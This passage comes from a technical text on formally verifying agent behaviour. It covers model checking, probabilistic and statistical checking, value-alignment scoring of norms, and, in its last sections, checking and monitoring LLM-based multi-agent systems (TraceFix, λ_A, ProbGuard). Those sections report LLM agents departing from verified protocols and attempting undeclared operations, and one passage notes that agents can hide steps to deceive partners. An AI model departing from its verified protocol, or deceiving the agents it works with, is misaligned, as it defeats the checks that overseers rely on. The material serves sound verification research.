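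They also checked the whole robot on the grid. It always reaches its target, but AJPF could not verify that the humans never fall, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the second human. They exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the first human never falls, while the second falls with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move takes it to the far corner, the safe square nearest the target, and from there it can't reach the second human in time. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad options later.

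The probability of 0.72 applies only to this grid. In an earlier experiment with small physical robots, the rescuer saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Those "humans" moved steadily, and the rescuer could not cross the arena in one step. The proof about the engine would be the same in either setting, so we can't use it to predict how often anyone gets hurt.

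An autonomous taxi depends on its beliefs in a similar way. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, wrote a Gwendolen agent that drives passengers around a grid. If it can't avoid a collision, it should hit whatever will damage the vehicle least. They checked this for one ride with three obstacles around the taxi, each causing low, moderate or high damage. AJPF explored 25,465 states, up to 444 steps deep, and confirmed that the taxi chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate one. The check covers all 27 ways of assigning damage levels to the obstacles, but only one layout of the grid. It also relies on the taxi's beliefs, so if the sensors mistake a wall for a hedge, the taxi may hit the wall and still satisfy the property.

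Proving what an agent does given its beliefs is not enough to show that a car is safe on the road, which requires a second proof about the car's motion. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives an example with cruise control. Loos and colleagues had already proved, from the equations of motion, that cars do not collide if they accelerate only when they are a safe distance from the car in front and otherwise brake. The safe distance depends on both cars' speeds, their brakes and the reaction time of the driver or system. AJPF then verified that a Gwendolen agent, which also tries to drive at the speed limit, accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results support the claim that the cars do not collide, as long as the car calculates the distance correctly and the agent brakes when it should.

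That calculation may depend on components that are much harder to verify than the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, which AJPF could check, while neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images. All information passes through the agent and a component that explains its choices. If the rover turns back because it believes there is an obstacle, an operator can ask why and look at the image. This would make a false belief easier to detect, but only after the rover has acted on it. The designers had not yet implemented the proposed architecture.

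### How choices multiply

Ana's program has three plans for one goal, and their guards never overlap, so she always has exactly one option. In larger programs, several plans may apply at once, and each may set further goals with plans of their own. If a goal has two plans that always apply, and each plan is a single action, there are 2 ways to achieve the goal. If each plan has two subgoals, and each subgoal can succeed in n ways, the goal above them can succeed in 2n² ways, because there are two choices of plan and n ways to achieve each subgoal. With four levels of goals, there are already 32,768 ways to succeed.

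This assumes that nothing fails. BDI agents are attractive partly because they can try another plan when one fails, but this makes the number of possible runs grow much faster. Suppose that every action may fail, that a plan fails as soon as a subgoal fails, and that the agent then tries the other plan. If a subgoal can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, a plan can succeed in s² ways and fail in q = f + sf ways. The goal can then succeed in 2s²(1 + q) ways and fail in 2q² ways.

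| Levels of goals | Ways to succeed, no failures | Ways to succeed, with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 352 |
| 3 | 128 | about 17.5 billion |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 10^41 |

Testing every run is infeasible at the fourth level, and even at the third. A model checker may do far better because it merges runs that reach the same state. When the agent in this example executes an action, its intention stack records the current plan at each of the four levels, which subgoal it has reached at the upper three, and whether each plan is a first or second attempt. That allows at most 2^11 = 2,048 different stacks. If completed actions leave no other trace, the 10^41 runs all pass through these few states. But if every action adds a lasting belief, runs with different histories reach different states, and the model checker loses most of its advantage. A programmer who wants a checkable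 agent therefore has a reason to delete beliefs that no plan will use again.

### Generating a model for a faster checker

Recent tools combine the two routes, using an interpreter to generate the states and a faster checker to evaluate the property. AJPF can export its models to SPIN and PRISM, as it did for the robot and the hole. Yang and Holvoet report that PRISM was the fastest in a comparison of the three tools, though the largest case had only 408 states.

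Yang and Holvoet's own language, vGOAL, is an extension of GOAL for specifying decisions with an emphasis on safety. A state consists of each agent's beliefs and its current goal. To build the model, their translator uses the same decision procedure as the vGOAL interpreter to calculate what each agent may do next, and repeats this until it has found every state. An agent with several goals pursues them one after another, so the translator can reuse an earlier calculation if the agent returns to the same beliefs and current goal. Yang and Holvoet prove that the resulting model is equivalent to the specification.

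The translator can produce two kinds of model. One is an ordinary transition system for the model checker NuSMV, which evaluates CTL formulas, so designers can ask whether success always remains possible. AJPF's property language cannot express that question. The other is a Markov chain, a transition system in which the steps out of each state have probabilities that add up to 1. The model checker Storm uses it to calculate how likely a property is to hold. Yang and Holvoet tried both on a logistics system with three mobile robots.

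For the Markov chain, the specification must state how likely each action is to succeed. A designer can estimate this for a robot picking up a crate by having the robot try a few hundred times. For Ana's request to Ben, the only evidence may be a few earlier requests, and his answers may have depended on the balance at the time.

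## From yes or no to a degree of satisfaction

A model checker usually answers yes or no, but the measure of value alignment that Osman and d'Inverno propose needs a degree of satisfaction, sd(p, e). At least three numbers could serve as this degree: the probability that a property holds, the share of states or of time in which it holds, and the distance between some quantity, such as the balance of favours, and its permitted limit. These are easy to confuse, though they differ widely for Ana and Ben. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), for instance, describes the same quantity in one sentence as both the probability that a state satisfies a set of properties and the degree of satisfaction.

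### The probability that the property holds

We can model the neighbours as a Markov chain, in which every step has a probability. Suppose that in each turn either Ana or Ben, with equal chance, wants to ask for help, and the other grants every request at once. A neighbour who has received one more favour than the other breaks the asking norm with probability 0.1 and otherwise lets the turn pass.

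The balance property requires d to stay between −1 and 1. Because the two neighbours behave alike, we only need to record whether the balance is even, someone is one ahead, or d has left the range. From an even balance, the next request always puts someone one ahead. After that there are three possibilities in each turn:

- With probability 0.5, the neighbour who is behind asks, and the balance is even again.
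- With probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the neighbour who is ahead breaks the norm, and d leaves the range.
- With probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the turn passes.

Multiplying and adding these probabilities turn by turn gives the table below. Once a run leaves the range, it stays in the last column.

| After turn | Even | One ahead | Has left the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
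| 3 | 0.225 | 0.7025 | 0.0725 |
| 4 | 0.3513 | 0.5411 | 0.1076 |

The balance property therefore fails with probability 0.108 within four turns and with probability 1 over an endless run. From any balance inside the range, the chance of leaving the range within the next two turns is at least 0.05, so the chance of staying inside for 2n turns is at most 0.95^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

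If the neighbours break the norm with probability b instead of 0.1, the first violation comes after 1 + 3/b turns on average. That is 31 turns for Ana and Ben, and about three million for a pair who give in to temptation one time in a million. Both pairs eventually fail with probability 1, so for a safety property the probability is informative only with a time limit.

Probabilities can also replace the fairness assumption behind the response property. If Ben grants each request with the same probability q, whatever he did before, he refuses n requests in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. As long as q is above 0, this approaches 0 as n grows, so Ana eventually gets help with probability 1 if she keeps asking. With q = 0.01, she needs 100 requests on average. This still assumes something about Ben, but Ana can compare the value of q with her experience.

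### How often, and by how much

Finding the share of time in which the balance is acceptable requires the chain to continue after a violation. How it continues depends on the asking norm. The narrow norm does not cover someone who is two ahead, so they ask whenever they want to. The wider norm does cover them, and they break it with probability 0.1 each time. Under either norm, nobody can ask when three ahead.

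In the long run, the chain must enter each balance as often as it leaves it. Under the wider norm, this means that for every turn the neighbours spend even, they spend 2 turns with one of them one ahead, 0.2 with one of them two ahead and 0.02 with one of them three ahead. The balance is in range when they are even or one ahead, which is 3 turns out of 3.22, or 93 per cent.

Let the margin for the distance be 1 − |d|. It is 1 when the balance is even, 0 at the limit, and −2 when someone is three ahead.

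| Measure | Narrow norm | Wider norm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the property holds for four turns | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Probability that it holds for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run share of turns in range | 88% | 93% |
| Long-run average margin | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The two norms differ only in what happens after a first violation, so the probabilities are the same but the other measures differ. Under both norms the average margin is positive, even though d will eventually reach 3 or −3. Which measure matters depends on the harm. If a single violation ends the friendship, Ana needs the probability. If each lopsided week is a small annoyance, the share of time is more useful, and if the annoyance grows with the size of the debt, she needs the margin.

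The share of states in which d is in range is less useful than any of these. It is 9 of 19 states (47 per cent) in the 19-state model, but 3 of 7 possible balances (43 per cent) in the Markov chain, which has no separate states for waiting. The share therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the behaviour. It also gives a state the neighbours hardly ever visit the same weight as one they visit every other day.

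### When an agent chooses

The chain treats Ana's breaches of the norm as chance events. If she decides each time whether to comply, we need a Markov decision process. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) defines this by a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next states for each action in each state. A strategy picks an action in every state. Fixing a strategy turns the process into a Markov chain, in which every property has a single probability. Without a fixed strategy, a checker can only report the highest and lowest probabilities across all strategies.

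Value iteration computes the highest one. It starts with L₀(s) = 1 for the states the checker is looking for, here those out of range, and 0 for the others. Each round then applies

L_{i+1}(s) = max over actions a of Σ_r P(s, a, r) · L_i(r),

where P(s, a, r) is the probability that action a leads from s to r. After i rounds, L_i(s) is the highest probability of reaching one of those states from s within i steps.

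Suppose that Ben still breaks the narrow norm with probability 0.1, but Ana chooses when to ask. If she is one ahead with two turns left, the balance goes out of range with probability 0.5 if she asks at her next opportunity, and 0.25 if she holds back once and asks at the following one. Asking sooner therefore gives the maximum. Over four rounds, the maximum probability from an even balance is 0.429. Taking the minimum in each round instead, which means that Ana never asks when ahead, gives 0.054. The answer of 0.108 lies between these and holds only for someone who breaks the norm one time in ten.

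A program also needs a rule for when to stop iterating. If it stopped as soon as a round changed the result by less than 0.001, it would return about 0.97 for the probability that the original Ana and Ben ever leave the range. The correct answer is 1, so the error would be about thirty times the change in the last round. Kueffner and colleagues describe a safer method that also computes upper bounds and stops when they are close enough to the lower bounds.

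### Estimating the number by simulation

If the model is too large for exact calculation, a program can run it many times and count how often the property holds. This is statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give the standard bound on the number of runs, which Okamoto proved in 1959 and which most people know as Hoeffding's. For the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make k independent runs, where

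k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln 40 / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many, 73,778, while raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes only 26,492. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, so a system with 10^38 states needs as many as the example of Ana and Ben, and the program has to store only the current state of each run. The drawback is that, at 95 per cent confidence, one answer in twenty may be off by more than the stated error.

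Budde and colleagues found that many tools give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence levels allow, typically because they rely on the bell-curve approximation. If the true probability of failure is 0.01 and a tool makes 50 runs, the probability that none fails is 0.61. In that case, the approximation gives an interval of zero width at 0, which excludes the true value despite the stated 95 per cent confidence. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. This interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, and for an error of 0.01 it needs a little under 10,000 runs in the worst case.

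Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it looks narrow enough also breaks the guarantee, which holds only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they find the mistake in most earlier work on decision processes with unknown probabilities. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, so the program may stop at any time. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

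Runs alone cannot settle a question about endless behaviour, however many we observe. Suppose a log of Ana and Ben contains a thousand turns in which someone was tempted, and nobody broke the norm. The probability of a breach could still be 0, in which case the balance property holds for ever, or one in a million, in which case the property fails with probability 1. Kueffner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the checker knows which steps are possible, or a lower limit for the probability of every possible step.

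### Scoring a norm against a value

A designer choosing between norms also needs to know how good the resulting behaviour is. Sierra and colleagues treat a value as a set of preferences between states. For an agent and a value such as equality, Prf(s, s′) measures, from −1 to 1, how much the agent prefers s′ to s. To score a norm, they apply it to the transition system and average Prf over every step of every resulting path. Since there may be too many paths to list, they also give a version that samples paths of a fixed length.

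Sierra and colleagues use the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with taxes. If both players cooperate they get 6 each, if both defect they get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other player gets nothing. One norm takes a third of all gains. Another is progressive and takes 0, 3 and 5 from gains of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. They sampled 20,000 paths of ten games for each case, with players who acted at random or always made the same move.

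A norm's score depends on how the value is defined and how the players behave. If equality means a small relative gap between the players' total gains, and one player always makes the same move while the other varies, the progressive tax scores best. The flat tax does no better than no tax, since taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged. Sierra and colleagues also try other definitions of equality, including an extreme one in which an agent cares only about its own gain. If that agent always cooperates against a random opponent, no tax scores best, followed by the flat tax and then the progressive tax. When both players act at random, the three norms score the same under every definition.

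A measure of the gap between the players also cannot show that the progressive tax reduces the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 3, which is what they get if both defect.

Averaging over steps can also ignore everything between the first and last states of a path. This happens when the preference between two states is the difference between their scores, as in the first reading of equality, because the steps then add up to the last state's score minus the first's. If Ana and Ben prefer states with a smaller imbalance, a month in which d goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0 scores the same as a month in which d starts and ends at 0 and never passes 1.

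*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the method for Markov decision processes and applies it to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the step from safe to unsafe counts −0.2 and the step from unsafe to an accident −0.4, and the average over four paths is about −0.22. The slow norm scores higher, as it should. But a score of 0 means only that nothing got better or worse, so a car that started in an accident and stayed there would also score 0.

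The example also lists probabilities, such as 0.9 for staying safe when driving slowly, but the calculation does not use them and leaves out whatever happens in the other tenth of cases. Barez and Torr assume for simplicity that all paths are equally likely, as Sierra and colleagues do for transitions. For Ana and Ben, this assumption would give breaching the norm the same weight as keeping it, although keeping it is nine times as likely in the Markov chain. Barez and Torr also acknowledge that nobody has tested the method empirically.

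### Searching for the best norms

Once norms have scores, a program can search for the highest-scoring norms. Montes and Sierra (2022) do this for a simulated society with taxes in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. They score a set of norms by the expected value of its final states, but note that one could instead use the average or minimum over all the states on a path.

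The society has 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100, divided into five equal groups from poorest to richest. In each step, every group pays a share of its wealth into a common fund. The fund grows by 5 per cent, and each group gets a share of it back. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. If the authorities catch them, they pay the tax plus a fine. The norms therefore have twelve adjustable numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine.

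Montes and Sierra define two values on a scale from −1 to 1. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness means punishing evaders, and its score is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1. They searched for good norms with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates, and tested each candidate on 500 simulated paths of ten steps.

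| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes at all) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two, negative if both are negative | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that are best for equality make most evaders the richest people in the society, because everyone else pays. Searching for a compromise works much better, but the last two rows are too close to rank with confidence. For 500 runs scored from −1 to 1, Hoeffding's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.12 at 95 per cent confidence. The actual error may be much smaller, but a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

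Montes and Sierra use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to calculate how much each norm contributes to the improvement in the score. They add the norms one at a time, record how much each improves the score, and average over all possible orders. For equality, the tax rates contribute 0.50 out of a total improvement of 0.61. For fairness, the total improvement is 1.52. The shares of the fund, the detection rate and the fines contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each, and the tax rates contribute 0.19.

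Redistribution punishes evaders as much as fines do. Under the norms that are best for fairness, the poorest group pays a tax of 1 per cent and gets only 2 per cent of the fund, so an evader who falls into it stays there. But the group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are kept poor too. Fairness is defined only by where the evaders end up, so the search did not penalise norms for keeping honest agents poor. Fines don't deter anyone in this model either, since the evaders try to evade however large the fine is.

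*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys other ways of finding norms automatically. IRON creates norms while the agents are running and is designed to avoid conflicts and unnecessary norms. Another method weighs several possibly conflicting objectives of the agents and the system. Each method can optimise only the objective that someone has given it.

### Combining several properties into one score

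In Osman and d'Inverno's formula, if I(p) is the importance of property p, and the value has n properties, the alignment of e is

A = (the sum of I(p) · sd(p, e) over all n properties) / n.

In their example, fairness in a mutual aid community has two properties. The first, p1, concerns balanced give and take, and has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5. The second, p3, requires an equal division of work among the volunteers, and has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The result is

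(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 / 2 = 0.475.

They describe this as a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 0.95 / 1.5 = 0.633. With their formula, a community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75, so the score of 0.475 is out of a maximum of 0.75, not 1.

Dividing by the number of properties also makes the score depend on properties that do not matter. The single parents' taxonomy, which links fairness to its properties, contains a third property, p2, to which they give importance 0. The definition keeps such properties in the taxonomy and only leaves them out of the drawing. If the formula counts p2, the score falls to 0.95 / 3 = 0.317, although nothing about the community has changed. Dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values avoids this. Absolute values are needed because Osman and d'Inverno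 allow negative importance for things that a community opposes, so positive and negative weights could otherwise add up to 0.

The choice of divisor doesn't affect the ranking of communities with the same weights, because it changes every score by the same factor. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on Osman and d'Inverno's notion of values, derives rankings of this kind from its alignment functions. The divisor does matter if someone sets a threshold, such as "approve the app if the alignment is above 0.5".

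An average can hide a serious failure with either divisor. Suppose that in another community p1 has satisfaction 0.95, but p3 has 0 because one volunteer does all the work. The sum is again 0.95, so this community scores 0.475 or 0.633, the same as the first. A designer who considers such a division of work unacceptable could report the lowest satisfaction next to the average, or set a minimum for each property. Montes and Sierra apply the same idea when they search for the highest minimum.

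The formula's inputs must also be on the same scale. For the calculation above, Osman and d'Inverno assume satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, but their detailed definitions of p1 and p3 produce values from −1 to 1. A complete failure would contribute nothing on the first scale but count against the community on the second.

### A property that rewards greed

Osman and d'Inverno express the single parents' idea of balanced give and take as p1, which requires the ratio R of a person's requests to their offers to be greater than 1. This is backwards, since someone who requests more than they offer satisfies it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the opposite condition, more offers than requests, as an example.

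The degree of satisfaction has the same fault. They define it as (R − 1) / (max R − 1) if R is above 1, where max R is the highest ratio the designer expects, and as R − 1 otherwise. The table below shows the scores of three users with max R = 10. The fourth column swaps requests and offers, and the last uses the smaller of R and 1/R.

| Requests | Offers | As printed | Swapped | Smaller of R and 1/R |
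|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The ratio as printed gives the greediest of the three a perfect score. It is undefined for someone who never offers anything, the person the parents complained about, because it divides by zero.

Swapping the numbers removes the reward for greed but still does not describe balanced give and take, because the person who asks and offers equally often gets 0 and the one who gives the most gets 1. If we count favours done instead of offers, two neighbours also cannot both satisfy the swapped property. Every favour Ana receives is one Ben has given, so if she has given more than she has received, he has given less than he has received. The last column comes closer to what the parents asked for. It is highest at balance, falls in both directions, and stays between 0 and 1, as the alignment formula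 requires.

The alignment of 0.475 is based on a satisfaction of 0.5 for p1, which Osman and d'Inverno call mediocre and attribute to incentives that encourage people to volunteer. By the printed definition with max R = 10, a satisfaction of 0.5 means R = 5.5, or eleven requests for every two offers. If better incentives led people to offer more, R would fall and so would the score. The arithmetic is correct, but with this definition of p1 the result partly measures how greedy the community is.

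A model checker would not detect this mistake, because it evaluates whatever property it is given, and more simulation runs would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Testing the definition on a few users whose behaviour everyone can judge, like the three in the table, quickly reveals it. This test is worth doing before any search for norms, because a program that looked for the norms with the highest score on the printed p1 could select norms that make it hard to offer help.

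## When the model does not match the agent

A proof about a transition system applies to an agent only if the system allows whatever the agent will do. To make this exact, we can match every situation the agent may get into with a state of the model, and require three things:

- The agent's starting situation matches the model's starting state.
- Each situation agrees with its matching state on every fact that the property mentions.
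- Whenever the agent can go from one situation to another, the model has a step between the matching states.

A model over-approximates an agent if it contains every path the agent can take and also some that the agent never takes. As with abstraction in model checking, we can use such a model to prove that something never happens, but not that something is possible, because the path that makes it possible may be one the agent never takes.

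A log of past behaviour errs in the other direction. It contains only things the agent can do, but the agent may be able to do other things too. For example, if the log records Ben doing a favour and never refusing one, we know he can help, but he may still refuse tomorrow.

| Claim that holds in the model | If the model allows too much | If the model allows too little |
|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | true of the agent | may be false |
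| Something can happen | may be false | true of the agent |
| Something always remains possible | may be false | may be false |

A proof about a model may not hold for the agent if the model omits even one step the agent can take. Under the asking norm, which bans requests from a neighbour exactly one favour ahead, the model of Ana and Ben has 7 reachable states, and d stays between −1 and 1 in all of them. If Ben sometimes does Ana a favour she didn't ask for when d is 1, d rises to 2. The norm no longer applies to her there, so she may ask again and take d to 3. She can't go further because, in the model, neither neighbour may ask for help that would take d above 3 or below −3. Adding the unrequested favour raises the number of reachable states from 7 to 12. The original proof contained no mistake, and rechecking it would not have revealed the missing step.

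The steps that modellers most easily leave out by mistake are those they believe to be impossible. A model that allowed every step at every moment would match any agent, but no "never" claim worth proving would hold in it. A useful model therefore has to leave some steps out, and each omission is an assumption that the agent will not take that step.

### Partners whose design is unknown

Suppose Ana's software assistant finds a chair-lending service that strangers' assistants also use. Ana's assistant can read the interaction protocol, which specifies who may send what to whom, but not the other assistants' programs. In the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, Osman (2008) proposed a way for an agent to decide whether to join such an interaction.

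Checking the protocol alone establishes only what is true for every group of participants, for example that the protocol has no deadlock. Whether a particular loan will go through depends on who takes part. If the protocol requires a deposit by card or in cash, it has a path to a completed loan. But if Ana can pay only in cash and the lender accepts only cards, they cannot follow that path.

Checking the agents' own programs would answer more questions, but the agents' owners have reasons to keep those programs private. A bidder at an auction, for instance, doesn't want to reveal its bidding strategy. Even a checker with access to a program may be unable to use it, because the relevant constraints are often implicit in the code. Osman adds that agent specifications usually permit so many interactions that the checker soon runs into state explosion.

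In Osman's compromise, each agent publishes a few constraints that matter to the others, such as "I can pay only by PayPal", and keeps the rest to itself. The language for these constraints has two predicates, *must* and *can*. The model checker takes as input the protocol, written in a small process calculus, the published constraints, and a property in the mu-calculus. The checker is fewer than 200 lines of Prolog because agents are supposed to run it themselves.

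An agent runs the check once it knows its partners but before it commits to the interaction. The check shows whether joining with these partners would violate any of the agent's own constraints, which may include conditions about whom it trusts. Osman calls this run-time verification, but the checker explores the interaction's possible paths rather than monitoring the one it takes.

The agent must know what to check, and with how many participants. To find out whether an auction encourages bidders to tell the truth, an auctioneer should check it with one auctioneer and two bidders. Osman applied the method to a travel agency, an auction with trust constraints, and a simulated response to a flood. In the flood scenario, an agent in a running interaction checked the possible next ones. A separate check, made from outside before any interaction ran, covered the whole set of linked interactions.

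Published constraints make the model smaller by removing steps, so the result depends on the constraints being true. If a lender says that it never cancels a loan, and the checker removes the cancellation step, the proof does not cover a lender who cancels. An agent that wants to deceive its partners can choose which step to hide. As with norms that only some agents obey, it is safer to rely on a constraint that something other than the agent enforces. For example, if the service cannot take card payments, no agent can pay by card, whatever it has published.

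### Agents without a plan library

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program turns this text into actions, such as sending a message or running a command. Anyone can read the three plans in Ana's BDI program and see when each applies, but a language model has no such list. It computes its choices using a very large number of learned parameters, and nobody knows how to read the guards of its plans from them.

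Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) name three features of these agents that break the usual assumptions of process calculi in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The same input can lead to different outputs, messages are in ordinary language with no fixed format, and their meaning can drift as agents pass them on. The first is less of an obstacle than they suggest, because CCS and CSP can already describe an agent that may do either of two things. The other two are harder, because a handshake in CCS needs two matching actions. If Ben replies "Saturday might work, let me see", the modeller has to decide whether that is `help`, `refuse` or an action that the model lacks.

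#### Leaving every decision open

One response is to make no assumption about which option the language model will choose. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that share resources and send each other messages. For example, if a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for changes, the model being checked has a branch for each, and the checker explores both even if the language model would almost always approve.

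A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the protocol. It first lists the agents, the shared resources and the message channels. Then it describes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation similar to program code, and a tool translates this description into the specification language TLA+. A model checker searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages left unread at the end. If the checker finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to repair the protocol, and the checker runs again.

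Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks. The checker accepted 30 protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In a typical deadlock, a coordinator stops after receiving the expected number of messages, while another agent, whose tool has failed, still has to send one more. A test would reveal the deadlock only if the tool happened to fail at the wrong moment.

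They then had agents based on a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, carry out the tasks in simulation, with 432 runs for each of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow the verified protocol, and a monitor rejects undeclared channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Agents have the protocol as instructions, without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
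| A mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents talk in a chat room, without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Livelock means the agents keep acting but make no progress. The checker had shown that the protocols in the first row cannot deadlock, yet 8.8 per cent of the runs got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute this to agents departing from the verified order of steps, which the monitor does not check. The monitor also rejected 1,354 operations that the protocols didn't contain, about three per run. The model's branches cover every choice the protocol offers, but not an agent's departures from the protocol.

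Stricter enforcement makes the agents' behaviour match the model more closely. With the mediator, fewer runs got stuck, but the agents could not adapt when a tool failed, so they met every objective in fewer than half the runs.

Xia and colleagues measured the effect of checking by comparing protocols that had passed with protocols that had not, on 15 tasks and with the same monitor. Runs got stuck 14.1 per cent of the time with protocols that had passed, compared with 31.1 per cent with the others. Checking the protocol therefore helps even though the agents follow it imperfectly.

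The proof covers only safety. Xia and colleagues don't require the agents to finish, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, as Ben may keep refusing Ana. They also don't check the quality of the work. When the checker ran out of time, some repairs removed retries or branches from the protocol. The proof is valid for the simplified protocol, but that protocol may no longer do what the task needs.

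#### Proving things about the program around the model

The program that surrounds a language model is ordinary software. Developers often define it in a configuration file that names the language model, its instructions, its tools and the maximum number of rounds. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates such files into a typed lambda calculus, a formal language of functions in which each function has declared input and output types. The language model appears as a function that takes text and returns text.

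Liu proves that a well-typed agent either produces output of the right type or stops with a defined error. A second theorem states that a loop with a limit of n rounds ends after at most n, whatever the language model writes. This assumes that every call to the model or a tool ends, and that each round starts at most one further round. If Ana's assistant may run for 20 rounds and can send one request per round, it will ask Ben at most 20 times, even if he always refuses. The theorem does not establish whether he helps or whether the requests are polite.

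A limit on rounds also limits the cost. Liu's formula for the maximum cost is the limit on rounds times the price of the most expensive call, so 20 rounds at 1 cent per call cost at most 20 cents. But the proof covers only one call per round, although a round can include a call to the language model and another to a tool. Liu's own test of the formula allows for two calls per round. If tool calls also cost 1 cent, the limit should be 40 cents.

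The calculus treats the language model as deterministic, which means assuming a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much the output varies, and at 0 the same input is supposed to give the same output. The first example in Liu's paper, however, uses a temperature of 0.7. The limit on rounds holds whatever text the model returns, so it doesn't depend on determinism, but a claim that two agents behave identically would.

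Liu also used the calculus to look for mistakes in 835 configuration files from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 786 of them (94 per cent), something was missing, such as the instructions or a way to stop, but a missing part did not always mean a faulty agent. When Liu examined a sample of 50 reported errors by hand, 23 were false alarms because the missing part was elsewhere in the project's code. In those cases the configuration file was an incomplete model of the agent. Once the checker also read the Python code, only one of the 23 false alarms remained.

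#### Learning a model from past runs

Another approach is to record what the agent does and estimate a probability for each step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes two systems that do this. ProbGuard builds a Markov chain from earlier runs and uses it during a new run to estimate the risk of a violation. In driving scenarios, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent while the agent still completed 80 per cent of its tasks. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent is running and uses a probabilistic model checker to evaluate properties on it.

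ProbGuard offers a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that with enough observed runs, its estimate is very likely to be close to the true value. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, so a new language model or new instructions may make the old runs irrelevant. The states of the chain must also record whatever affects the agent's next step.

Suppose Ben has granted 50 of Ana's 100 requests. A chain with a single state for "Ana has asked" gives him a probability of 0.5 of helping each time. It predicts that he will refuse the next five requests with probability 0.03 and eventually help with probability 1. This is correct if Ben decides by tossing a coin. But he would also have granted 50 requests if he strictly alternated, in which case he never refuses twice in a row, or if he granted the first 50 and then fell out with Ana, in which case he may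 never help again. If Ben alternates, another thousand requests would not correct the chain. Adding his previous reply to the state would distinguish all three cases.

A learned chain also has no step for an event that never occurred in the recorded runs, unless its designer adds one. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of a hundred, there is a 13% chance that 200 recorded runs will contain no such deletion. Checking the chain would then wrongly show that the agent never deletes the wrong file.

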